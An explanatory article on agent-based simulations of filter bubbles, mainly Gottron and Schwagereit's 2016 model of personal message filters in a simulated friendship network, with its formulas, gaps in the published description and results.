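# Agent-based simulation of filter bubbles: how personalised filtering with user feedback can narrow what people see

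## What a filter bubble is and how one is simulated

A filter bubble is a state in which personalised selection leaves a user seeing a narrow range of content. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and popularised it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Search engines, news sites and social networks hold far more material than anyone could read, and by then most of the large ones selected from it differently for each user. Pariser feared that repeated selection of this kind would give people more of what they already clicked on and less of everything else.

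Agent-based simulation is one way to test whether personalised filtering narrows what people see. Researchers write a program in which a community of simulated users, called agents, receive filtered content and react to it. Their reactions train the filter, and the program records whether the range of content each agent sees shrinks. In an early example from 2016, the members of a friendship network have personal message filters. Later simulations cover online shopping, music listening and the spread of opinions.

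### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Pariser described the filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online" in The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), from the day his book was released. The filters use what a person has done, or what similar people like, and keep updating their predictions of what that person will want next. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser argued that this differs from older ways of choosing media in three ways. Each person is alone in a filter bubble, whereas a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is also invisible. For example, a friend of Pariser's got investment-oriented information about the oil company BP and had no idea why. Finally, people don't choose to enter the bubble, whereas viewers choose to turn on Fox News.

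People often use "filter bubble" interchangeably with "echo chamber", a term that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied to online communities. *Through the Newsfeed Glass* (Figà Talamanca and Arfini, 2022) distinguishes the two by cause and by level. An echo chamber is a whole network in which people mostly hear views like their own because they have chosen each other's company, which they can do offline and without any algorithm. In a filter bubble, an algorithm narrows what reaches one user. On a real platform the two causes mix, because the algorithm works from the user's own choices. A simulation can separate them by running the same agents with the filter switched off, since any clustering that remains must have another cause.

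Figà Talamanca and Arfini also object that Pariser assumes people go online with politics in mind, when many go for entertainment or company. A modeller therefore has to choose whether an agent has a political opinion or a list of interests, and "narrow" means something different in each case.

### One turn of the feedback loop

Personalisation usually means ranking items and showing only the top ones. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) rank items by a score R(u, i, t), the estimated relevance of item i to user u at time t, and the system shows the k items with the highest scores. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the feed code that the social network X published in January 2026 also works this way. It collects candidate posts, scores them from the user's past behaviour and keeps those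 with the highest scores. The filter's relevance model produces the scores by estimating, separately for each user, how likely that user is to find an item relevant.

A patient enough reader can see every item in a ranked list unless the list is cut off at some point. Every item below the cut-off is then equally hidden, whether it ranked just below it or last.

Suppose a feed shows two posts a day, chosen from four candidates on football, cooking, politics and music. The relevance model estimates the chance that a user, Ana, will like them at 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, so she sees football and cooking. She clicks on football and skips cooking. For each topic it showed, the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 after a click or towards 0 after a skip, so football rises to 0.64 and cooking falls to 0.45. The estimates for politics and music don't change, because Ana had no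 chance to react to those posts. Football and cooking still have the highest estimates, so she sees them again the next day.

That is one turn of the feedback loop, in which the filter selects, the user reacts, and the reaction retrains the filter. Small differences can determine whether the loop shuts a topic out for good or lets it in within a few days. If Ana clicks on cooking every other day from then on, the estimate for cooking never drops below 0.45 and politics never appears, even if she would have clicked on politics every time. If she skips cooking twice more, its estimate falls to 0.36 and politics takes the slot. If the modeller made estimates for unseen topics drift slowly upwards, the same user would get a wider feed.

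### Agents, and why researchers use them

An agent-based model consists of agents, an environment, and rules for how the agents interact with it and with each other. Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, stress that the modeller works only at the level of the individual, then runs the program to see what the population does. The economist Thomas Schelling built one of the first such models in the social sciences about fifty years ago. His agents had only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, and no rule required segregation, but they still sorted themselves into sharply segregated districts.

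For recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, songs or posts, Adomavicius and colleagues describe a typical cycle:

- The program starts with a population of users, a catalogue of items, a database of ratings and a first set of recommendations.
- In each round some of the users consume a recommended item, with a probability that the modeller sets.
- Each of them works out how much it liked the item, and then may or may not report a rating.
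- The recommender adds the new ratings to its database, prepares the next recommendations, and logs its accuracy along with whatever else the researchers want to track.

Many models also include an adoption rate, the probability that a simulated user picks a recommended item instead of choosing independently. At a rate of zero, the recommender has no influence, which makes that run a natural baseline for judging any narrowing.

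Outsiders can rarely get the data they would need to study filter bubbles in real users instead of simulated ones. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's published code is not enough, because nobody can work out how varied a given feed is from a scoring rule without the users' histories. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to platforms' internal data. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a conference keynote about the scheme (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

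Even with better access, a feedback loop may need months or years to show its effect, and few field studies run that long. A stored dataset is of limited help because it records how people reacted to the recommendations they got, not how they would have reacted to different ones. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that in experiments on live platforms, users who get no recommendations still see what their friends share. The friends may be getting recommendations, which can then indirectly affect the control group.

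A simulation can rerun the whole community without the filter. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) compares runs that start from identical conditions, some with recommendations and some without, so any later difference in the network comes from the recommendations. No platform can do that with its actual users. However, the causal claim holds only inside the model until someone checks the assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues call those assumptions heavy, and add that simulations are poor at revealing effects nobody thought to look for.

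### Narrowing, homogenisation and change of opinion

Saying that a simulation "produced a filter bubble" can refer to any of three outcomes. Individual narrowing means that what one user sees or consumes becomes less varied over time. Homogenisation means that what different users see or consume becomes more similar. Change of opinion means that what users believe shifts. Researchers have reported all three in the same debate, but they need not occur together.

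Suppose Ana reads about football, tennis, jazz and opera, and Ben reads about politics, cooking, jazz and opera. The usual measure of how alike they are is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two users share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here it is 2/6, or 0.33. If a filter learns each user's favourites and drops jazz and opera from both feeds, Ana and Ben each see two topics instead of four, and their similarity falls to 0.

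A recommender that pushes popular material could reverse this change by adding jazz and opera to both feeds. Each user's range then doubles and their similarity rises from 0 to 0.33, so individual narrowing reverses while homogenisation increases. A filter could also leave both users with only jazz and opera. Each would then have lost half of the original range, and their similarity would be 1.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, built this distinction into their measurements. They place every item on a line according to its genre. Inter-user diversity is the variance, across users, of the average genre each user consumes. Intra-user diversity is the variance of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over all users. They define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. If Ana's average is −2 and Ben's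 is +2, the variance between them is 4, and if each one's own consumption has a variance of 1, the effect is 4/1 = 4. If their averages were −1 and +1 instead, with the same variance within each one's consumption, the effect would be 1.

Something close to that happened in their simulation, in which 1,000 agents each consumed one item in each of 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption pulled all the agents towards the most common genres. Inter-user diversity fell sharply and intra-user diversity hardly changed, so the filter bubble weakened by this definition. Yet the average agent consumed about as narrow a range as before, only closer to what the others consumed. Anwar and colleagues are open about this, but someone who read only that "recommendations reduce filter bubbles" would probably think that each person saw a wider range of items.

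Other studies define the term differently. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of algorithmic systems and found that each study of filter bubbles used its own definition and metrics. Such studies may therefore appear to contradict each other only because they define or measure filter bubbles differently.

A feed can narrow without changing its user's opinions. Ana could lose jazz and opera from hers and not change her mind about anything. A model whose agents have interests but no opinions cannot be used to study opinion change. In models whose agents do have opinions, those opinions change according to a rule the modeller wrote for the effect of exposure. That rule needs its own evidence, because in several experiments that Pappalardo and colleagues review, researchers changed what real users saw and found no significant change in their attitudes.

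### Measures of variety and kinds of filter

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a user's attention spreads over topics. If p is a topic's share of that attention, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all topics. Four topics with equal shares give 2 bits, four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.36 bits, and a single topic gives 0. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides content into topics. If "football" is a single topic, a feed that shrinks from ten kinds of football story to one has an entropy of 0 throughout.

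The Gini coefficient measures inequality among counts. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of counts, divided by 2n² times the average count, where n is the number of items. Four songs with 7, 1, 1 and 1 plays score 36/80 = 0.45, and four songs with equal plays score 0. Over a whole catalogue, a rising Gini coefficient means that demand is concentrating on the most popular items. Barlacchi and colleagues also compute it for each user's own history, treating a rise as a loss of diversity. This per-user version covers only items the user has consumed at least once, so it can miss differences in variety. Ten songs played once each and two songs played five times each both score 0.

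Modellers can draw each agent's interests from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to 1. Each share is the agent's level of interest in one topic. In the distribution's simplest form, a single number, α, controls how uneven the shares are. With four topics and α = 0.1, a typical draw might be 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.00, which describes an agent interested almost entirely in one topic. With α = 100, it might be 0.27, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.24, which describes an agent with almost no preference between topics. A low α therefore makes the agents' interests narrow before any filter has run, so modellers need a baseline to measure how much narrowing the filter adds.

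Pariser's two kinds of evidence, what a person has done and what similar people like, correspond roughly to the two main families of filters. Content-based filtering compares an item's attributes with a profile of the user. If Ana's profile is 0.8 football and 0.2 cooking, an article that is half football and half cooking scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an article purely about football scores 0.8. Collaborative filtering can ignore what the items are about and use only the record of who consumed what. If Ana and Ben both liked songs A and B, and Ben also liked song C, the filter recommends song C to Ana.

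Matrix factorisation is a common form of collaborative filtering. It starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are blank because most users have never interacted with most items. The method fits a short list of numbers to each user and each item, so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a value close to the known rating. The same calculation then predicts the missing ratings. If Ana's numbers are 2 and 1 and a film's are 1.5 and 1, her predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The numbers have no preset meaning, though one of them may correspond to something recognisable, such as how much action a film contains.

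The families probably fail in different ways. A content-based filter tends to recommend more of what is already in Ana's profile. A collaborative filter can recommend a topic she has never tried, but it tends to recommend popular items to everyone because it has the most data on them. Neither tendency always holds. Adomavicius and colleagues cite simulations in which some families of algorithm were much less prone than others to concentrate on items that were already popular, so a finding about one recommender may not apply to another.

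## Personal message filters in a friendship network: how the simulation works

Gottron and Schwagereit (2016), in *The Impact of the Filter Bubble*, simulated a social network of 10,000 agents who write short messages to their friends. Each agent has its own filter, which shows it at most 20 messages at a time and learns from the ones the agent rates as relevant. The researchers, at the University of Koblenz-Landau in Germany, wanted to measure how personalisation affects a whole community. They knew of no earlier systematic, large-scale analysis of this, with either real data or simulated users.

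The program first gives every agent a set of interests and links the agents into a network. It then repeats five steps. The agents create messages, the network delivers them, the filters choose which ones to show, the agents rate what they see, and the filters learn from the ratings.

### Interests and words

Both the agents' interests and the words they write come from Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical model of text. A topic in LDA is a list of word probabilities. A football topic might give "goal" a probability of 0.08 and "oven" almost none. Each document has its own mix of topics, and each word is generated by randomly drawing a topic from that mix and then a word from that topic, without regard to word order. Researchers usually use LDA as Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) did in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, to infer the topics that probably produced a collection of real documents.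 Gottron and Schwagereit instead use it to generate artificial text.

In this version, each agent has a mix of topics, instead of each document. The program draws each agent's interest profile over 100 topics from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01. With α this low, an agent's largest topic takes up a little over 60% of the profile on average, and one to three topics usually cover 80% of it.

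Suppose Ana's profile is 0.60 football, 0.25 cooking, 0.10 politics and 0.05 music, with almost nothing for the other 96 topics. This profile stays the same throughout the simulation, whatever messages she reads.

The topics are artificial too. Each is a list of probabilities over a vocabulary of 10,000 meaningless words, which the program draws from a second Dirichlet distribution with β = 0.001 for every word. With this setting, about two dozen words typically account for at least nine-tenths of a topic, and two topics rarely share any of their main words, so a word almost always identifies its topic. Real words are more ambiguous ("strike" could be about football or a labour dispute), so filtering by words is easier here than on a real platform.

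Every message is ten words long. A typical message of Ana's has about six football words, two or three cooking words and one or two from politics or music. The chance that all ten words are about football is 0.60¹⁰, or 0.6%. On a real platform, a post usually sticks to one subject, and a friend might post about football one day and politics the next. Because each of Ana's messages is instead a small sample of all her interests, the sender's name is an unusually good guide to what a message contains.

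### The friendship network

The program builds the network by preferential attachment, a method in which newcomers tend to link to members who already have many links. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, proposed it in 1999 to explain why a few members of real networks, such as popular web pages, have far more links than the rest. The network grows by one member at a time. The probability that a newcomer links to member i is

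k(i) / Σ k(j),

where k(i) is the number of links that member i already has and the sum covers all existing members.

Gottron and Schwagereit start with ten agents that are all friends with each other, and each newcomer makes five friends. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick any of the ten, because each has nine links. After it joins, the five agents it picked have ten links each, the other five have nine, and the newcomer has five, for a total of 100. The second newcomer's first link therefore goes to each of the picked agents with a probability of 10%, to each of the others with 9%, and to the first newcomer with 5%. Early members keep gaining links faster than later ones, which Barabási and Albert call a "rich-gets-richer" phenomenon.

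The finished network has 49,995 friendships, or an average of ten friends per agent. Most agents have fewer than that. *m* being the number of links per newcomer, the share of members with exactly *d* friends in a very large network of this kind is

2m(m + 1) / (d(d + 1)(d + 2)),

according to *Asymptotic behavior and distributional limits of preferential attachment graphs* (2014). With m = 5, about 29% of agents have only five friends and two-thirds have eight or fewer. About 0.3%, or some 30 agents out of 10,000, have 100 or more.

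The friendships never change after that, so Ana can't drop a friend who bores her or find a new one who shares her tastes. Interests don't affect the initial friendships either. This is useful here because no agent starts out in an echo chamber, and the choice of friends can't explain a later narrowing. But the model can't show what a filter adds when a user's friends are already alike, which is the usual situation on a real network. Gottron and Schwagereit planned to study changing friendships and networks based on common interests in later work.

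### Writing, delivering and filtering

At the start of each round, every agent writes a random number of messages. Each agent has its own average, and the mean of these averages across the community is 2.42. Gottron and Schwagereit took that figure from statistics on how many tweets people write per day, so a round corresponds roughly to a day.

The program then delivers each message to all of the writer's friends. Nobody can reshare messages, so they can't go viral, and Ana sees only messages written by her own friends.

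This rule and the fixed interests together mean that Ana's filter can't change what reaches Ben. What she sees has no effect on what she writes, and what she writes is all her friends get from her. The simulation therefore amounts to 10,000 separate feedback loops, and the community matters only as a source of messages. Gottron and Schwagereit suggest that if well-connected users have a biased view, the bias may spread through the community. That may be true of real networks, but it can't happen under these rules.

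Next, each agent's filter scores the messages in her inbox, ranks them and shows her the top 20. How much this hides depends on how many friends she has. The published description is unclear about whether inboxes start each round empty. If they do, an agent with five friends gets about 12 messages in an average round, and her filter hides none of them. With ten friends she gets 24 and misses four. With 100 friends she gets 242 and misses 222. Two-thirds of the agents have eight friends or fewer, and eight friends send about 19 messages, so most filters would have nothing to hide in an average round.

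### Core messages, peripheral messages and ratings

Ana now rates each message she sees. Her rating depends on whether the message falls within her core interest, the set of topics that covers 80% of her profile. A program can find this set by adding up her topics from the largest down until the total reaches 80%. Football makes up 60% of her profile and cooking brings the total to 85%, so these two topics are her core interest and the other 98 are peripheral.

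Messages mix topics, so the program classes each one by comparing the probability that Ana would have written it using only her core topics with the probability that she would have written it using only her peripheral ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds, and the message counts as core if they are above 2.

Suppose a message has two words instead of ten, "goal vote". "Goal" has a probability of 0.08 under Ana's core topics and 0.001 under her peripheral ones, while "vote" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.03. The odds are (0.08 × 0.001) / (0.001 × 0.03), or about 2.7, which is high enough to classify the message as core. If "goal" had a core probability of only 0.05, the odds would be about 1.7, which is too low, and the message would be peripheral.

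The odds in the simulation are seldom that close. Topics share so few words that a word's probability under the wrong topics is usually far below 0.001, and the odds are either very large or close to zero. In effect, a message counts as core if most of its words are core words. The exact threshold probably matters little, and Gottron and Schwagereit say that the model behaves very similarly as long as the classification is consistent.

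In Gottron and Schwagereit's preliminary tests, an agent classed more than 90% of her own messages as core, and about 5–20% of the messages of any random other agent. The second figure looks high, because each of the 100 topics makes up 1% of the average agent's profile, so a core of two topics should account for only about 2% of what other agents write. The reason for the gap isn't clear, because they describe the odds in words and give no formula. It may come from how the program handles messages that mix core words with others. Even among Ana's own messages, only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, consist entirely of core words. If a program rounds the tiny probabilities to zero, a mixed message gives odds of 0/0, and the programmer has to decide how to class it.

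Once the program has classed a message as core or peripheral, it picks the rating at random. Ana rates a core message as relevant with probability p_core and a peripheral one with probability p_peripheral. If 12 of the 20 messages she sees are core, and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, she rates on average 12 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 11.2 of them as relevant.

These two numbers represent everything a real user might do with a feed. They are the same for all agents and all rounds, so the twentieth message gets as much attention as the first, and a fifth football message in a row is as welcome as the first. If Ana doesn't rate a message as relevant, the filter treats it as rejected, though real users often enjoy a post but scroll past it without reacting. In newer work, such as *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), language models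 generate the users' reactions instead.

Gottron and Schwagereit had no data from which to estimate the two probabilities, so they varied each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 combinations for each type of filter. Some of these describe odd users. With p_core at 0.2 and p_peripheral at 0.8, for example, Ana would mostly approve of messages outside her main interests. They ran each combination for 100 rounds, with a new random network and new interest profiles, because preliminary runs had settled down by then.

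### The content filter

Gottron and Schwagereit tested two relevance models, one based on a message's words and one based on its sender. The content filter keeps two counts for every word t. The first, cr(t), is the number of messages containing the word that the agent has rated as relevant. The second, cn(t), is the number that she saw and did not rate as relevant. From these the filter estimates the probability that a message with the word in it will be relevant:

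p(R | t) = (cr(t) + C) / (cr(t) + cn(t) + 2C)

C is a smoothing constant that keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there is little data. Without it, a word Ana had seen once, in a message she didn't like, would get an estimate of 0/1 = 0.

The score of a whole message c is the product of the estimates for its words:

p(R | c) = ∏ p(R | t), over the words t in c

A single zero would therefore sink every later message containing that word, whatever else it was about.

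Gottron and Schwagereit don't report the value of C, so the examples here use C = 1 for illustration. If Ana has seen "goal" in ten messages and rated eight of them relevant, the word's estimate is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.75. If she has seen "vote" in four messages and rated one relevant, its estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 3 + 2) = 0.33. A word she has never seen gets an estimate of 1/2.

A message might contain six different football words, each with an estimate of 0.75, and four words that are new to her. It would score 0.75⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.011. A message with six political words, each at 0.33, and four new words would score 0.00009. The estimates for single words differ by a factor of about two, but the scores differ by a factor of 130. Both scores are far too low to be realistic probabilities of relevance, but this doesn't matter because the filter uses only their order.

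When C is small, one unlucky rating can be enough to remove a topic from the feed. After one unsuccessful appearance, a word's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if C is 0.5, to 0.33 if C is 1, and only to 0.48 if C is 10.

The method is based on the binary independence model, a classic technique for ranking search results. The model treats the words in a document as independent of each other, an assumption that the textbook page *The Binary Independence Model* describes as "far from correct" but often satisfactory in practice. Gottron and Schwagereit's formula differs from the usual one. In the version given in *Probabilistic information retrieval* (2009), a chapter of the same textbook, a word that is equally common in relevant and irrelevant documents has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In their version, the estimate for such a word moves towards the share of all messages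 that the agent approves of.

This means that how readily an agent approves of messages in general also affects what the filter favours. If Ana approves of nine messages in ten regardless of subject, familiar words end up with estimates near 0.9, while a new word gets 0.5. The filter then favours familiar words, although she has no preference between topics. If she approves of one message in ten, the estimates for familiar words fall towards 0.1 and the filter favours new words.

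### The author filter

The author filter ignores the words. It keeps the same two counts for each friend b instead, and gives every message from that friend the same score:

p(R | b) = (cr(b) + C) / (cr(b) + cn(b) + 2C)

Again with C = 1, suppose Ana has seen eight messages from Ben and rated six as relevant. His score is (6 + 1) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.7. Ana has seen four messages from Clara and rated one as relevant, so Clara's score is (1 + 1) / (1 + 3 + 2) = 0.33. A friend whose messages Ana has never seen scores 0.5.

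If Ben sends three messages, the author filter ranks all three above anything from Clara, even if Clara's latest is full of football words and Ben's are mostly about politics. The content filter would rank these messages the other way round. The author filter also has much less to learn. For an agent with ten friends, it needs ten estimates, and each message she rates changes one of them, whereas the content filter needs estimates for hundreds or thousands of words.

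Both filters start with no information, so every friend and every word scores 0.5 in the first round, and most or all of the messages are tied. A programmer needs a rule for breaking ties, and choosing at random is the safest. If the program kept messages in order of delivery, friends near the top of an agent's list would arbitrarily get more early exposure. Ties remain common in the author filter in later rounds because all messages from one friend have the same score.

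### Gaps in the published description

The paper includes pseudo-code (an outline of the program in semi-formal notation) but no link to the program itself, so anyone rebuilding the model has to decide several details themselves.

The most important ambiguity is whether the program empties the inbox each round. In the pseudo-code, each round adds the friends' new messages to an agent's inbox, and no line removes the old ones. Read literally, this means that an agent with five friends has about 121 messages in her inbox after ten rounds and 1,210 after 100. Her filter would then choose 20 from a growing pile, and it could show her the same favourites round after round and learn from them each time. If the program does empty the inbox, the same agent gets about 12 messages a round and usually sees them all. In the paper's prose description, the filter discards everything below the cut-off,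 which supports this second reading but doesn't settle the question. The two versions could easily produce different amounts of narrowing, especially among agents with few friends.

A second problem is in the line that collects the relevant messages. Whenever an agent rates a message as relevant, the printed instruction sets her list of relevant messages to everything she was shown, plus that message. This appears to be a slip for an instruction that adds only the new message to the list. As printed, the instruction would make the filter count every message she saw as relevant after a single approval. Even if Ana approved of only one message in ten, this would happen in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of rounds in which she saw 20 messages, and the filter would learn almost nothing about her preferences. The corrected program also has to clear the list at the start of each round.

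Gottron and Schwagereit also write that the number of messages an agent creates follows a Laplace distribution. This continuous, symmetrical distribution can produce fractions and negative numbers. It needs both a centre and a width, but they give only one parameter. With a width of 1, about 4% of draws would be negative for a centre of 2.42, and 30% for a quiet agent with a centre of 0.5. A Poisson distribution would make more sense, because it produces only whole numbers from zero upwards and needs only an average. Blei and colleagues use one for document length in the original LDA model.

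The agents' individual averages follow a "χ distribution", which could be the chi distribution or the better-known chi-squared distribution. With a mean of 2.42, the chi distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.7 and the chi-squared distribution about 2.2. If the averages follow the chi-squared distribution, the community would have many more agents who hardly write, and a few who write a great deal.

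Finally, it isn't clear whether the content filter counts a repeated word once or every time. The binary independence model records only whether a word is present, which suggests once. But with these settings, ten words drawn from a single topic include only about seven different words on average. If repeats counted once, a single-topic message would have about seven factors in its score, and a message on several topics would have more. Since each factor is below 1, the filter would favour single-topic messages before the agent had rated anything. Counting every occurrence avoids this.

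The published settings are as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 |
| Fully linked starting group | 10 agents |
| Friends each newcomer makes | 5 |
| Topics | 100 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 10,000 |
| α, for the agents' interest profiles | 0.01 |
| β, for the words in each topic | 0.001 |
| Words per message | 10 |
| Average messages per agent per round | 2.42 |
| Share of the profile that the core interest covers | 80% |
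| Odds above which a message is core | 2 |
| Messages shown per round | 20 |
| p_core and p_peripheral | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05 |
| Rounds | 100 |

With an inbox that starts each round empty and the slip corrected, one run of the program looks like this:

```
give each agent a profile, a writing rate and an untrained filter
link the agents by preferential attachment

repeat 100 times:
    for each agent a:
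        outbox[a] = new messages drawn from a's profile
    for each agent a:
        inbox[a] = all messages in the outboxes of a's friends
        shown[a] = the 20 highest-scoring messages in inbox[a]
        relevant[a] = empty set
        for each message c in shown[a]:
            p = p_core if c is core for a, otherwise p_peripheral
            with probability p, add c to relevant[a]
        update the counts in a's filter from shown[a] and relevant[a]
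```

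## Personal message filters in a friendship network: signs of narrowing and results

At the end of each round, the program has a list of the messages each agent saw and a list of those it rated as relevant. Gottron and Schwagereit look for three signs of a filter bubble in the first list. The agent may see mostly messages within its core interest, hear from only a few of its friends, or see only a small part of the vocabulary. They knew of no existing measures for filter bubbles, so they devised one for each sign.

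All three measure exposure, meaning what the filter shows an agent. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 empirical studies and found three recurring types of filter bubble: in what the algorithm shows, in what the user does, and in user preferences that reinforce themselves. Only the first can develop in this simulation, because the agents' interests and rating habits never change.

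### Core share, active contacts and active vocabulary

Core share is the fraction of the messages an agent sees that fall within its core interest, the few topics that make up 80% of its profile:

core share = core messages shown / all messages shown

Active contacts is the fraction of an agent's friends whose messages it still sees:

active contacts = different friends who wrote the messages shown / all the agent's friends

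Active vocabulary is the fraction of all words in the simulation that it still sees:

active vocabulary = different words in the messages shown / 10,000

Suppose Ana has 40 friends, and the 20 messages in her feed come from eight of them. If 15 of the messages are core, and all 20 together contain 90 different words, her core share is 15/20 = 0.75, her active contacts are 8/40 = 0.2 and her active vocabulary is 90/10,000 = 0.009. Gottron and Schwagereit average each measure over all agents to describe the whole community, so an agent with five friends counts as much as one with 300.

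Twenty messages of ten words can contain at most 200 different words, or 2% of the vocabulary, under any filter, and repeated words lower the figure further. An active vocabulary below 1% is therefore less alarming than it looks. A calculation from the published settings gives about 31 different words (0.3%) if all 20 messages are on a single topic, and about 190 (1.9%) if they are spread evenly over all 100 topics. This makes active vocabulary a rough guide to how many topics a feed covers.

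Active vocabulary can also reveal narrowing that core share misses. If Ana's feed contained only politics, which is outside her core interest, her core share would be 0, which could suggest a feed full of new subjects. But her active vocabulary would be only 0.3%. Shannon entropy, which later simulations use, would also detect this narrowing.

### Why contacts and vocabulary need a longer window

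If Ana hears from eight of her 40 friends in one round, they may be the same eight every round or a different eight. Only the first case is a lasting loss of contact. Gottron and Schwagereit therefore also count the friends she has heard from over a longer period, such as the last ten rounds. If the same eight keep appearing, her share of active contacts is 0.2 by either count. If eight new friends appear each round, she hears from all 40 within five rounds, and her ten-round share is 1. Comparing the two shares roughly shows how fast her circle changes.

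They treat vocabulary the same way, and the longer window has a second advantage there. Over ten rounds, a feed spread over all topics would contain about 1,070 different words, compared with about 54 for a feed on a single topic. That is a ratio of about 20, compared with six for a single round, so the ten-round figure separates narrow feeds from varied ones much more clearly.

### Precision as the benefit

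A filter that narrows what people see may still be worth having if it finds what they want. To measure this benefit, Gottron and Schwagereit use precision, a standard measure for search engines. Precision is the fraction of the messages shown that the agent rates as relevant, and a filter is meant to raise it.

In this model, however, precision depends almost entirely on core share. If s is the core share, the expected precision is

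s × p_core + (1 − s) × p_peripheral.

If the two rating probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a core share of 0.73 gives a precision of 0.64, and a core share of 0.10 gives 0.26. If both probabilities are 0.5, precision is 0.5 whatever the filter does.

Precision, the filter's benefit, is thus nearly the same quantity as core share, the first sign of a filter bubble. Gottron and Schwagereit acknowledge that one can see a high core share as a benefit, because it spares users off-topic messages, or as a harm, because it hides their lesser interests. Two filters with the same core share have nearly the same precision, however many friends or words each one hides. One filter can still do better than another on active contacts and active vocabulary without losing precision.

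In the simulation, precision rose as agents gave more positive ratings, partly because agents who approve of nearly everything produce high precision under any filter. The runs in which the two probabilities differed widely are more informative, and both filters achieved high precision in those runs.

### The runs and the five groups of agents

The simulation tests each filter on all 441 combinations of p_core and p_peripheral, for a total of 882 runs of 100 rounds each. Agents prefer core messages in 210 combinations, prefer peripheral messages in 210, and have no preference in 21. The simulation appears to run each filter only once per combination, so the results have no error bars, but neighbouring combinations are similar enough to serve as a rough check on each other.

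To find out who is affected most, Gottron and Schwagereit also ranked the agents by number of friends and divided them into five groups, each accounting for 20% of the network's links, with the best-connected agents in the first group. They don't give the sizes of the groups, so the following estimates use the formula in *Asymptotic behavior and distributional limits of preferential attachment graphs* for the share of members with a given number of friends.

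| Group | Share of agents | Friends per agent | Average messages received per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best connected) | 3% | 29 or more, average 58 | 140 |
| 2 | 11% | 14–28 | 45 |
| 3 | 19% | 9–13 | 25 |
| 4 | 29% | 6–8 | 17 |
| 5 | 38% | 5–6 | 13 |

The first group is therefore only about 345 of the 10,000 agents, and it is very mixed. According to the textbook *Network Science*, the biggest hubs in this kind of network grow with the square root of its size. The ten founding agents start with nine friends each, and the network then grows from 45 friendships to 49,995, a factor of 1,111. The square root of 1,111 is about 33, so a typical founder ends up with about 300 friends.

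### Core share levels off

Under the content filter, core share has two plateaus. It levels off at about 73% on average in runs where agents approve of core messages more often than peripheral ones, and at about 13% where they prefer peripheral messages. The gap is wider among the best-connected agents, at 87% and 4%. Core share changes steeply between the plateaus, around the line where the two approval probabilities are equal.

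This shape means that the strength of an agent's preference hardly matters. The filter uses its scores only to rank messages, so once it has enough ratings to tell which kind of message an agent prefers, a slight preference has much the same effect as a strong one. Real users almost always prefer some topics to others, and Gottron and Schwagereit conclude that filter bubble effects appear as soon as users show any such preference.

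The author filter produced similar but slightly less extreme plateaus. Core share among the best-connected agents reached 80%, compared with 87% under the content filter. This is probably because the author filter can only choose between friends, and every friend writes about a mixture of topics. Even a friend with exactly Ana's interests would send her some messages she classes as peripheral.

Gottron and Schwagereit attribute the stronger effect on well-connected agents to the number of messages these agents receive. An agent with 58 friends gets about 140 messages in an average round, so the filter can fill its 20 places with only those the agent is most likely to approve of. When an agent gets only a dozen messages, the filter can't be this selective. This explanation doesn't depend on the details of either filter, so the pattern would probably hold for other filters with a fixed number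 of places to fill.

### The author filter cuts off more friends

The two filters differ more in the other two signs, which Gottron and Schwagereit plot for the best-connected group over the longer window. Under the author filter, active contacts drop as soon as agents give any positive ratings. Under the content filter, active contacts start higher, decline more slowly, and stay fairly high unless agents approve of more than about 60% of messages.

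Active vocabulary follows the same pattern, which surprised Gottron and Schwagereit because the content filter is the one that selects by words. The structure of the messages may explain this. If Ana's content filter selects football words, it can pick messages from many different friends, each of whom mixes in a few words from other interests. An author filter that keeps selecting the same friends also keeps showing her the same few interests.

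They tentatively prefer the content filter on this evidence because it gives comparable precision and hides fewer friends and words. They add that other algorithms need testing before anyone relies on this result. The comparison also depends on the artificial vocabulary. If words were ambiguous, the content filter would make more mistakes and its precision might no longer be comparable.

### How early favourites stay in place

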